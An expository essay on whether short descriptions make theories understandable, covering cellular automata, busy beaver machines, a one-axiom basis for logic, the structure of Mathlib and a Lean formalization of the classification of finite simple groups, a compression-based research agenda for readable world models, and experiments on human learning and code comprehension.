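Under Rule 110, a cell becomes live if it or its right neighbour is live, unless all three cells in its neighbourhood are live. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that this rule is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Groups of live cells travel along the row at steady speeds against a regular background, and they change when they collide. Cook arranged them so that the collisions perform the steps of a simple kind of program that can imitate any Turing machine. The starting row must contain patterns that repeat forever in both directions.

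It follows that no algorithm can determine, for every such starting row, whether a given group of cells will ever appear, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. But universality doesn't make any particular row hard to predict (a row of dead cells stays dead), and it doesn't show that running the rule is the quickest way to see 1,000 rows ahead. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods came closer to showing that in 2006, when they proved that predicting Rule 110 is as hard to speed up with parallel processors as any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Nor does universality prevent understanding, since general-purpose programming languages are universal too, and people write programs in them that other people understand.

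The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld gave a different reply to pessimism about such rules, also in 2004. Because scientists rarely want to know the state of every cell, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for descriptions that group cells into blocks, discard most of the detail, and still follow an exact rule of their own. Rule 146 is an example one can check by hand. Its list is 10010010, so a cell becomes live only if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. Its patterns generally look irregular. But three live cells in a row can only have come from five live cells in a row, since no overlapping arrangement of 100 and 001 produces more than two adjacent live cells.

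We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all three are live. A block is full after three steps exactly when it and both neighboring blocks were full at the start. A stretch of 21 full blocks therefore loses one block from each end every three steps and is gone after 33 steps, whatever the surrounding cells do. Rule 146 is as easy to predict as Rule 90 if we track only full blocks, but this doesn't tell us what happens inside the other blocks.

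Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including Rule 110. This is good evidence that irreducibility doesn't rule out all understanding, because a system can be universal in its details and still be predictable at a larger scale. But a coarse-grained description may leave out what a reader wants to know, and their search of small blocks found none for the other 16 rules, including Rule 30.

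### A table with ten entries

A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step it reads one cell, and an entry in its table gives the symbol to write there, the direction to move and the state to enter next. With five states the table has ten entries. This one appears in code on BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
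|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, enter D |
| E | write 1, go right, halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

The fifth "busy beaver" is a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps when started on a blank tape (all zeros). No other five-state machine that halts runs longer from a blank tape. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, so 44 bits are enough to specify this one. Its first four steps write four 1s, and its sixth and seventh erase two of them. A person could follow the steps by hand, but at one step a second, reaching the end would take about a year and a half.

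The machine halts if it reads a 0 in state E. This rule is easy to find in the table, but it doesn't show whether the machine will ever read a 0 in that state. Changing any of the ten entries produces a different machine, and the reader has to start the analysis again.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989. Four years later Pascal Michel proved that its table is equivalent to a rule about whole numbers. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* sets out the rule. The number x starts at 0, and each step depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the process halts.

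With this version, a reader can work out in a few minutes whether the machine halts. The values run 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196 and so on, and the fourteenth update gives 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine halts. Formulas from the same proof give the number of machine steps in each update, so the reader can also recover the total of 47,176,870. The reader can also predict the effect of some changes. For example, starting from x = 1 gives 9, 21 and 41, where the process stops. Michel's rule is more useful than the table, though not meaningfully shorter, because it describes the machine in terms of division and remainders, which readers already know how to handle.

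### What it took to prove the record

Proving that a five-state machine holds the record is much harder than showing that it halts, which only requires running it until it stops. One has to prove that every five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved it between 2022 and 2024.

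Removing duplicates and irrelevant variants left 181,385,789 machines. The collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each of which can prove that certain kinds of machines halt or run forever. A typical decider looks for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and is such that one step from any member leads to another member. Deciders dealt with all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines of code in the proof-checking language Coq.

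A collaborator known as mxdys released the complete Coq proof in the spring of 2024. When a proof covers millions of machines, checking it by computer gives assurance that reading it cannot. For the four-state result in 1983, Brady examined the last machines using "voluminous printouts" and reported being satisfied that none would ever stop. The Coq proof also confirmed that result. But people cannot necessarily learn from a proof that a computer can check, and Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper partly as a version for human readers.

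Many five-state machines stop or start looping almost immediately. Most of this effort went into others whose tables are exactly as long, so the collaborators could not have predicted from table length which machines would need 7,000 lines.

### A machine everyone can describe

The sixth busy beaver number was still unknown in November 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki. The record holder at that point runs for a number of steps too large to write out in ordinary notation, so its discoverer had to prove that it halts by reasoning about its behaviour at a higher level. When Brubaker wrote in late 2025, such reasoning had not yet settled whether 1,618 other six-state machines halt.

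The best known of these is Antihydra, whose behaviour also reduces to a short rule about whole numbers. The rule starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even, or with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The machine halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd values as even ones. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135.

Antihydra almost certainly never halts. Odd and even values seem to turn up about equally often, like heads and tails. After 2³⁸ updates (about 275 billion), the two counts were still close to equal, so even if every later value were odd, the machine would run for more than 137 billion further updates before halting. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the chance of the machine ever halting as less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion, assuming the values behave like coin tosses. No one has proved that it won't halt, and the page still listed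 the problem as unsolved in October 2026.

The five-state champion gives some reason to be careful with the coin-toss argument. A third of all numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the same kind of reasoning would have given that machine about a 1 in 290 chance of getting through its first 14 checks, and it did get through them. But researchers singled it out from an enormous number of machines because it ran for so long, and Antihydra's odds of halting are far longer than 1 in 290. The prediction that Antihydra never halts is good enough for most purposes, but not for establishing the exact value of the sixth busy beaver number.

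Antihydra resembles a problem that Lothar Collatz devised in 1937. His rule halves even numbers, and triples odd numbers and adds 1. The Collatz conjecture is that repeating this rule takes every positive whole number to 1. People have checked this up to at least 2 billion trillion. Nobody had proved it when Brubaker wrote, and nobody seems to have announced a proof since. As Brubaker explains, Antihydra is not known to encode the conjecture, although some accounts on social media say it does. The conjecture is about every starting number, whereas whether Antihydra halts depends on a single one, so a proof of the conjecture would not automatically settle the question for Antihydra. The same techniques might work for both.

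Researchers call machines like Antihydra cryptids. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* defines them as machines whose behaviour is completely described by a fairly simple mathematical rule that leads to an unsolved and presumably hard problem. Unlike Rule 30, Antihydra already has the kind of helpful redescription that Michel found for the five-state champion. Readers can say what each number stands for, calculate the next value, and make a confident guess about the long run; they only lack a proof that one event will never happen.

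Larger tables can make it even harder to tell whether a Turing machine ever halts. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that runs forever exactly if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742. Its table has 50 entries and takes about 333 bits to specify. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that they cannot prove the machine runs forever.

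### One axiom for logic

In January 2000 Wolfram's computer found a single equation from which all the laws of "and", "or" and "not" follow. Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, gives it as

$$((p \cdot q)\cdot r)\cdot(p\cdot((p\cdot r)\cdot p)) = r$$

The dot stands for NAND, so p · q means "p and q are not both true". That one operation is enough to define the other three. The standard axioms for it, which Henry Sheffer published in 1913, are longer:

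$$(a\cdot a)\cdot(a\cdot a)=a$$
$$a\cdot(b\cdot(b\cdot b))=a\cdot a$$
$$(a\cdot(b\cdot c))\cdot(a\cdot(b\cdot c))=((b\cdot b)\cdot a)\cdot((c\cdot c)\cdot a)$$

Wolfram's axiom uses the dot six times, compared with 17 in Sheffer's equations, and Wolfram showed that no simpler axiom would do. But Sheffer's equations are easier to understand. Since a · a means "not a", the first is the law that two negations cancel. The second means in effect that combining a with something always true gives "not a", and the third is a version of the rule for distributing "and" over "or". Wolfram's axiom doesn't correspond to any law that people use in reasoning.

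It is easy to check that the axiom is true of NAND by showing that the left side always has the same truth value as r. If r is false, both halves of the left side are true, so their NAND is false. If r is true, the halves reduce to "p and q" and "not p", which cannot both be true, so their NAND is true.

The hard part is showing that the rest of Boolean algebra follows from the axiom. Wolfram's 2025 essay *Who Can Understand the Proof?* describes a 307-step proof generated by a theorem-proving program. It derives Sheffer's axioms through lemmas, some as long as 60 symbols. Proving that p · q = q · p alone takes 104 steps. Most textbooks on Boolean algebra assume the equivalent laws for "and" and "or" from the start.

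Each step combines two earlier equations. Sometimes part of one equation already matches one side of the second, and the program replaces that part with the second equation's other side. In more than half the steps towards p · q = q · p, the program first has to replace variables in both equations with longer expressions to make them match. Wolfram admits that even the first step, which applies the axiom to itself in this way, is "pretty difficult to follow". A reader also can't tell from the lemmas the proof uses why they were the right ones. This operation yields 24 possible lemmas in the first round, of which the proof uses four, and 31,431 in the next, of which it uses 13.

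Wolfram writes that in a quarter of a century "nobody (including me) has ever made much headway" in understanding this proof, by which he means following and reproducing it. A computer can check it easily. The proof has many lemmas and would be far longer without them. Every lemma in the ladder example had an obvious use, but here the only much-used lemma that Wolfram recognises is p · q = q · p itself. He considers naming chunks of the proof so that people could memorise them, but sees little point unless the chunks connect to concepts that are useful elsewhere.

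Wolfram wonders whether irreducibility makes this inevitable, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. The program stopped at the first proof it found, other provers produced similar and usually longer ones, and none of them searched for a proof that people would like. A more illuminating proof may exist, and Wolfram has publicly challenged people to find one.

A reader can do a good deal with the axiom without understanding the proof. The theorem guarantees that every law of NAND follows from the axiom, so a reader who takes the theorem on trust can easily tell whether a given equation follows by checking every combination of true and false in a truth table, which takes only eight lines for three variables. If someone alters one letter of the axiom, a truth table will show whether the new equation still holds for NAND, but not whether it is still enough to generate the rest of logic,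 and the proof's 307 steps don't help settle that. A reader can find their way around the proof only mechanically, using a diagram that shows which lemmas each lemma depends on but not what any of them is for.

The axiom doesn't even determine whether the dot means NAND or NOR ("neither p nor q"). Exchanging "true" and "false" everywhere turns one into the other, and the equation holds for both. Sheffer's longer axioms have the same ambiguity, as would any list of equations, however long, written with only variables and the dot.

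## Long bodies of theory that readers can find their way through

Nobody has made much progress in understanding the 307-step proof behind Wolfram's one-line axiom. Yet mathematicians routinely use a library of more than two million lines and a theorem whose proof fills about 15,000 pages. They can do this because they seldom need to read more than a tiny part of the library or the proof.

### What makes a long theory navigable

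When a part of a theory has a name, readers can look it up and authors can reuse it without writing it out again. Arranging the parts in layers also helps, because a reader can start near the top and go down only as far as a question requires. Each part should depend on few others, since every dependency is something else the reader may have to read. Readers also need short statements of what the parts do, which they can trust without reading the parts themselves.

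In software engineering, David Parnas argued that programmers should divide a program into modules, each of which hides one design decision behind a small interface. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, apply the idea to Mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathlib constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences (sequences whose terms get arbitrarily close together), but outside a few files the library relies only on general results about the real numbers, such as the rules of arithmetic and the absence of gaps. Someone could therefore replace the construction and leave nearly everything else unchanged. Theorems work the same way, since a later proof depends on a theorem's statement and not on how it was proved.

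### Following one theorem through Mathlib

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, a group that includes the Fields medallist Michael Freedman, analysed a version of Mathlib from October 2025. It had 463,719 entries, mostly definitions, lemmas and theorems. One of the theorems, `infinitesimal_zero`, states that zero is an infinitesimal. To follow it, a reader needs these four lines:

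```
def IsSt (x : ℝ*) (r : ℝ) := ∀ δ : ℝ, 0 < δ → (r - δ : ℝ*) < x ∧ x < r + δ
def Infinitesimal (x : ℝ*) := IsSt x 0
theorem isSt_refl_real (r : ℝ) : IsSt r r
theorem infinitesimal_zero : Infinitesimal 0 := isSt_refl_real 0
```

Here ℝ\* stands for the hyperreals, the real numbers together with infinitely small and infinitely large ones. The first line defines r as the "standard part" of a hyperreal x if x lies between r − δ and r + δ for every positive real number δ. The second line defines x as infinitesimal if its standard part is 0. The third line states, without proof, the lemma that every real number is its own standard part. The last line applies the lemma to 0. Mathlib's proof of the lemma uses the theory of limits, but a reader can skip the proof because r obviously lies between r − δ and r + δ.

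Aksenov and colleagues also calculated how long the theorem would be without any names. They replaced each name with the definition or proof it stands for, and repeated this until only Lean's built-in terms were left. If an entry u mentions another entry vᵢ a total of wᵢ times, its expanded length is

$$|u|_G = \sum_i w_i\,|v_i|_G$$

where each built-in term has length 1.

| What a reader could open | Size |
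|---|---|
| The theorem's own line | 8 tokens (words and symbols) |
| All four lines | about 70 tokens |
| The whole of Mathlib, each entry once | 463,719 entries |
| The theorem with every name expanded | about 3.6 × 10³¹ terms |

At one term a second, reading the expanded version would take about 80 trillion times the age of the universe, because it repeats each part in full at every mention. Using names removes the copies, so a reader who opened everything the theorem rests on would face at most 463,719 entries. A reader who can trust the statements needs to open only four.

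This theorem is unusually easy because it is a special case of a more general result, but the rest of the library has a similar structure. An entry's expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of definitions beneath it, as it did with the lemmas in the ladder example. The library is about 300 layers deep, and its longest entry expands to some 10¹⁰⁴ terms. As written, however, the typical entry has between 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth. An entry 250 layers up is usually no longer than one near the bottom, though its concepts may well be harder.

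Aksenov and colleagues compare this with the way we write numbers. With names for 1, 10, 100 and so on, we can write any number below a million as a sum of at most 54 named numbers, whereas counting in ones could take 999,999. Names shorten some numbers more than others. In an example from *Flood and Harvest* (2026), with names for 3, 9 and 27, the number 27 takes one symbol but 25 takes five. For arbitrary strings of symbols, where order matters, a modest number of names can shorten the worst cases only by a constant factor. Measurements of Mathlib fit the number model better than the string model. The researchers conclude that the mathematics people value is the small part of all possible mathematics that names can greatly shorten.

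This is a narrower kind of compression than Kolmogorov's. A short program can print the digits of π, but the digits contain no known repeated pattern that someone could name.

Mathlib is a good example of a long theory that readers can comprehend. But the names that help them find their way through it also make it vastly shorter than it would otherwise be, so someone who thinks that understanding is compression could fairly cite Mathlib in support.

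### Libraries with less review

Dividing a library into named parts doesn't guarantee that the parts will be useful to anyone else. Asher and Pellegrino compared three libraries that people review, including Mathlib, with four that AI systems wrote with little line-by-line review. One of these four, Tau Ceti, has nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib. Between 14% and 37% of the definitions and theorems in the AI-written libraries were private, meaning that no other file can use them, compared with at most 4% in the reviewed libraries. In two of the AI-written libraries, at least half the text was in parts that the library uses exactly once. The figure for Mathlib was 31%. AI-written proofs also established more facts in passing, without turning them into lemmas that another proof could use.

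The purpose of a proof may explain some of this. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which contain about as many of these passing claims as some of the AI-written proofs. But few of the archive's definitions and theorems are private, so purpose doesn't explain that difference. Asher and Pellegrino measured code but did not ask anyone to read it, so their results show that the AI-written libraries make reuse harder, but only suggest that people would find them harder to navigate.

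### A proof of 15,000 pages

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. They are the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups on five or more symbols, 16 infinite families of "groups of Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American reports that some put it closer to 10,000.

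Most people who use the theorem need only the list. To prove something about every finite simple group, they can check the families one at a time and then the 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Group theorists showed in this way that every finite simple group contains two elements that generate all the others, and nobody knows a proof that avoids the list. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the theorem in Lean, using an axiom that lets an author omit any proof. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups for others to use, but does not prove that the list is complete.

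A reader who wonders why the list is complete can start with an outline, such as the one in Testa (2026), in *CFSG*. Suppose the list is incomplete, and let G be the smallest missing group. Every smaller group inside G breaks down into groups on the list. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that any finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down into cyclic groups of prime order. G cannot break down this way, so it has an even number of elements and must contain an involution, a transformation that undoes itself when repeated. Most of the remaining work is studying the elements that commute with an involution and showing that G was on the list after all. The outline needs only one sentence of Feit and Thompson's 255-page paper. For readers who want more detail, four specialists wrote a 350-page overview of the whole proof.

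All this depends on the summaries being right. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat trust and consensus as central to the theorem's history. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a gap that took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages to fill, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

### The computer-checked version

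In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete proof of the classification in Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines, about 18 times the length of Mathlib, in 24 days. Lean's kernel, the part that checks each logical step, accepted the whole proof.

The work turned up many errors in the published papers. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 departures from the published record that were more significant. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. John Walter's 1986 proof of it relied on a claim that, according to Huxiu, is false for the group PSL₂(49). Cook points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem itself is true. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a new result that avoids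 the false claim, and the list of simple groups did not change.

The Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups lets mathematicians rely on the theorem with much more confidence, but it does little to help them understand why the theorem is true. Reading the proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about four years. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, has a map of the proof, so readers can find a particular part. They will probably still turn to the original papers to learn the idea behind that part.

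A proof can be machine-checkable without being comprehensible, and vice versa. Walter wrote his argument for human readers, and it remained in the literature for 40 years, but no correct checker could have accepted it. People also have to read some of the Lean code themselves, because the kernel does not check whether the definitions match what group theorists mean. If someone had defined "sporadic group" wrongly, Lean might have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem.

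A machine-checkable text can also accompany a readable one. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a 16-million-line version of a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Permanent tags link each definition and theorem in the code to the corresponding passage in the text mathematicians already know.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Six weeks before Axiom's announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. The solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify for years, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists object that solutions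 now often appear in a rush, with no time to write them up properly or isolate what is new in them.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. One of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, which is already more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and he doesn't think that is necessarily a problem.

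The classification supports Nguyen's view because a field has relied for decades on a proof that nobody has fully absorbed. It also supports the medallists' view, because the overview and outlines that make the proof approachable came from the kind of slow work they want to protect.

### Ruthenis's argument that compression produces navigable theories

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, thinks a machine could do most of this organising simply by compressing what it knows. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a method for producing a model of the world that is separate from any AI agent and that people could read and use to solve problems such as AI alignment. Reading the model should be like studying a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together, and its hierarchy should let readers quickly find the information they want.

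The argument starts from how people understand subjects too large to hold in mind at once. They use chunking, which means they divide the subject into parts, understand each part, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts. Biologists think in cells, tissues and organs, and programmers think in functions and modules. Each step is "locally simple", or simple given the steps before it. Ruthenis infers that the world has a layered structure. One commenter doubted that experts' knowledge is generally in a form they can inspect. Ruthenis replied that everything people consciously know is, including all the results of science. The commenter answered that science is a collective effort, so it can only build on steps that people can mostly explain. The steps within one scientist's mind, such as judgments of "research taste", are often much harder to interpret. The commenter also guessed,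 very tentatively, that a readable model extracted from a future GPT-10 might be only as useful as GPT-6. Human knowledge is good evidence that readable models are possible, but it doesn't show that they can perform as well as unreadable ones.

Ruthenis then argues that the shortest lossless description of the world would have the same layered structure. If two things X and Y have some information in common, describing them separately states that information twice. In symbols, where H is the number of bits needed on average and I(X;Y) is the shared information,

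$$H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

It takes fewer bits to describe oaks in general once, and then say how each of 1,000 oaks differs, than to describe each oak from scratch. Doing the same for trees, plants and living things produces a hierarchy of descriptions.

A commenter on one of the follow-up posts found a gap in this reasoning. If the basic laws of physics are simple and deterministic, the laws and the starting conditions already generate everything else, so adding higher levels does not shorten the description. In Rule 146, for example, blocks of three live cells follow an easy rule of their own, but the shortest description of the whole pattern is generally just the eight-bit rule and the starting row.

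Ruthenis conceded the point and proposed a fix. Nobody can specify the starting conditions with unlimited precision, and increasingly fine details matter as time passes, much as if noise were continually added. Describing the higher-level patterns might then be the shortest way to supply the missing bits. This is plausible for real observations, which are always noisy and incomplete. But the hierarchy would then depend on the data, so we cannot assume that the shortest description will have one.

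### Counting length in Python

Even a neat hierarchy would be useless if its concepts were as opaque as a neural network's weights. Ruthenis therefore proposes to measure length in a language that people read, such as Python. The compressor must define any unfamiliar concepts it needs in that language, and it will choose the shortest definitions. A network with a billion 16-bit weights could take 16 billion bits to write out, so a neater definition that works as well should be shorter and be chosen instead. Ruthenis also argues that if people could eventually have discovered these concepts, a chain of steps must lead to them from what we know now, each simple given the ones before, and that the compressor would find the simplest such chain. A reader could start with any term, trace its definition back to familiar ones, and then work forward again.

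This is a good reason to expect something other than a network's weights, if a neater definition exists. The weak point is the assumption that the shortest definitions are easy to follow. One commenter observed that some Python programs are very hard to understand, and that terse ones are sometimes the worst. Ruthenis answered that the hope rests partly on the world not requiring such programs. A tiny definition can also introduce an unreadable language. Rule 110 takes eight bits to state and can carry out any computation, but a theory encoded in its starting row would be very hard to read.

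Ruthenis concedes that the result would probably include some "code-golfing", the practice of writing a program in as few characters as possible. Both of these lines of Python correctly test whether y is a leap year:

```
y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)
y%(4,16)[y%25<1]<1
```

The first line is the rule people learn, that every fourth year is a leap year except century years not divisible by 400. The second tests whether y is divisible by 16 if it is a multiple of 25, and by 4 if it isn't. The second line is 15 characters shorter, so at eight bits a character, the simplicity prior gives it 2¹²⁰ times as much weight. Someone who wanted to abolish the 400-year exception could delete the last condition in the first line, but the number 400 doesn't appear in the second.

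Ruthenis expects practical adjustments to deal with this. A formatting program could restore the spaces and give the variables longer names, but it would not turn the second line into the first. A penalty on running time wouldn't help much either, because both lines are fast.

Compression may also remove steps that readers need. Suppose a passage takes 100 characters and a name for it takes ten. Naming it means writing the name once beside the passage and again at each use. If the passage occurs twice, the name cuts the total from 200 characters to 130. If it occurs only once, the name raises the total from 100 to 120, so a compressor would leave the name out. Yet 31% of Mathlib's text is in parts that the library uses exactly once. People may separate such parts to make a long argument easier to follow, or because they expect someone to need them later. The shortest chain of definitions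 to a new concept may therefore not be the one with the smallest steps.

Tracing terms back could also take much longer than it did for `infinitesimal_zero`. That search ended after four entries because the reader already knew what real numbers were. In a model full of unfamiliar concepts, a reader might have to go through hundreds of layers to reach a familiar one. The bottom layer consists of Python's numbers and lists, and the reader can't learn from those what a term refers to in the world.

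Another commenter raised a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. Roughly, any computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex, so powerful models cannot all be short. Ruthenis replied that something highly complex can still be usable. Wikipedia is far too complex to fit in anyone's head, but people use it easily because they retrieve only what they want.

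The reply is right, and the same goes for Mathlib. But Wikipedia wasn't produced by searching for the shortest description. Its articles begin with summaries, and the same battle may appear in the articles on a general, a city and a war. A perfect compressor would remove that repetition, which is a large part of what makes Wikipedia easy to use.

Ruthenis has not yet tested the argument by building such a model. When the agenda appeared, one of its three main subproblems had a well-developed theory, another lacked a formal statement, and the third, how to divide up the data, had only preliminary ideas. One commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, thought the plan was very unlikely to fully succeed. The best evidence so far for locally simple steps is probably that Aksenov and colleagues found Mathlib's entries stay short at every depth,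 but people wrote and reviewed those entries for other readers.

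## Experiments on how length affects human readers

The people who wrote Mathlib's short entries judged from experience what other readers would find easy. To check such judgments, researchers have to give people descriptions of different lengths and record their answers. Psychologists and computer scientists have done this with sequences of tones, short functions, lists of if-then rules and rules for sorting pictures, all far smaller than a mathematical library. Most of their experiments test whether people can predict an output. A few test whether people can say what a change would do or what a term refers to, and hardly any test whether people can find what they need in a long text.

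### Patterns that people find for themselves

Some of the best evidence for short descriptions comes from experiments in which participants saw no description. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) describes how 215 people learned to recognise imaginary species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four features of their nuclei, such as size and shading, each with two possible values. Participants saw all the members and non-members of a species on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and said whether each belonged to the species.

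Feldman measured the complexity of a species by writing the shortest formula for it with "and", "or" and "not", and counting how many times the formula mentions a feature. These are examples with three features:

| Members of the species | Mentions of a feature |
|---|---|
| Those with a small nucleus | 1 |
| Those with a large dark nucleus or a small pale one | 4 |
| Those with a small nucleus that is not both dark and round, and those with a large, pale, round one | 6 |
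| Those whose nucleus has an even number of the properties "large", "dark" and "round" | 10 |

Psychologists had known since 1961 that people find some rules of this kind harder to learn than others. Six kinds of rule pick out four objects from eight, and their shortest formulas have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which exactly matches their order of difficulty. Feldman tested 41 kinds of rule. People gave fewer correct answers as the formula got longer, and more when fewer objects fit the rule than didn't. These two factors explained about half of the variation in scores.

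The last rule in the table takes only a few words of English, and anyone who knew it could sort the amoebas by counting. It is long in Feldman's language because there is no symbol for "an even number of", much as one of the two languages for the staircase light had no `xor`. The results suggest that people search for patterns in terms closer to "and", "or" and "not", but they don't measure how hard people would find the rule to use once they knew it.

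Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important but restricted in domain, and asked how far it might extend to other kinds of learning. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, partly addressed this question by testing regular and irregular categories in two dimensions. Minimum description length again gave a good account of how well people learned them.

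Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, looked for the same link in memory. In five experiments, 121 people learned sequences made of two tones, A and B (one experiment also used pictures). After hearing a sequence eight times or more, they had to press a key whenever a tone was wrong. The task also tests prediction, because a listener can notice a wrong tone only by expecting a different one.

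The researchers measured complexity in a small language with two instructions, "same" and "change", which can be repeated and nested. Eight As followed by eight Bs has a complexity of 6, and so does a sequence of 16 tones that alternates between A and B. The most irregular 16-tone sequence had a complexity of 23. Across ten 16-tone sequences, complexity correlated at 0.98 with a score that combined speed and errors. On the hardest sequences, listeners caught only 41% of the wrong tones. With 12 tones, the correlation fell to 0.63. With six tones, complexity had no effect once the researchers left out the sequence of six identical tones, probably because people can remember six tones without compressing them.

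A measure closer to Kolmogorov complexity predicted these listeners' performance less well than a description in terms of repetition and change. The measure estimates complexity from how often small Turing machines print a sequence, and it rates every 12-tone sequence in the study as about twice as complex as every six-tone one. Yet listeners did slightly better on the 12-tone AAAAAABBBBBB than on the six-tone ABAAAB.

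Even in the better language, codes that keep identical neighbours together predicted performance better across the experiments than the shortest codes did. The shortest code for ABBAAB, for example, treats it as three pairs, AB, BA and AB, and has a complexity of 5. A code that keeps identical neighbours together divides it into A, BB, AA and B, and has a complexity of 9. Listeners apparently grouped the tones first and then compressed the groups, so they missed some of the shortest descriptions. Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, later looked for signs of such compression in the brain.

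Planton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the longer sequences with their description language in mind. But they also tested every eight-tone sequence with equal numbers of As and Bs, and their measures still did better than the alternatives. The more serious limit is that both these experiments and Feldman's used very small objects and languages that suit people. The experiments are good evidence that people compress what they learn, as Wilkenfeld's account of understanding would predict. But participants had to find the pattern themselves, as in the C-test, whereas a reader of an explicit theory has to work out how to apply it.

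### Reading code

Programmers often face that problem. A program states exactly what it does, and the reader has to work out the consequences. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, collected very small patterns from code that was known to be confusing and tested them on 73 people. They call these patterns "atoms of confusion". One is C's conditional operator, which appears in the first of these two equivalent lines:

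```
b = a == 3 ? 2 : 1;
if (a == 3) { b = 2; } else { b = 1; }
```

The first line has 19 characters and the second has 38. Participants made significantly more mistakes about code that contained the confusing patterns than about equivalent code without them. In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout (2021) repeated the experiment in another language with 132 computer science students. The students were 2.7 times as likely to make a mistake with some patterns as with the equivalent code, and 56 times as likely with one.

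These large effects on the ability to predict an output are not due to length alone. The conditional operator is shorter than the alternative, but students may also have seldom used it. A programmer who sees it every day may read it without trouble. Such programmers exist, since *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found the known patterns about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects.

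Some of the same researchers later asked programmers to think aloud while working out what such code does. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) report that people can get the right answer without understanding the code and the wrong answer despite understanding it. They question whether checking answers is enough to study comprehension, a doubt that applies to most experiments in this field. Testing more than one task would help, because a programmer who reached the right output by a lucky mistake would probably go wrong when asked what a change would do.

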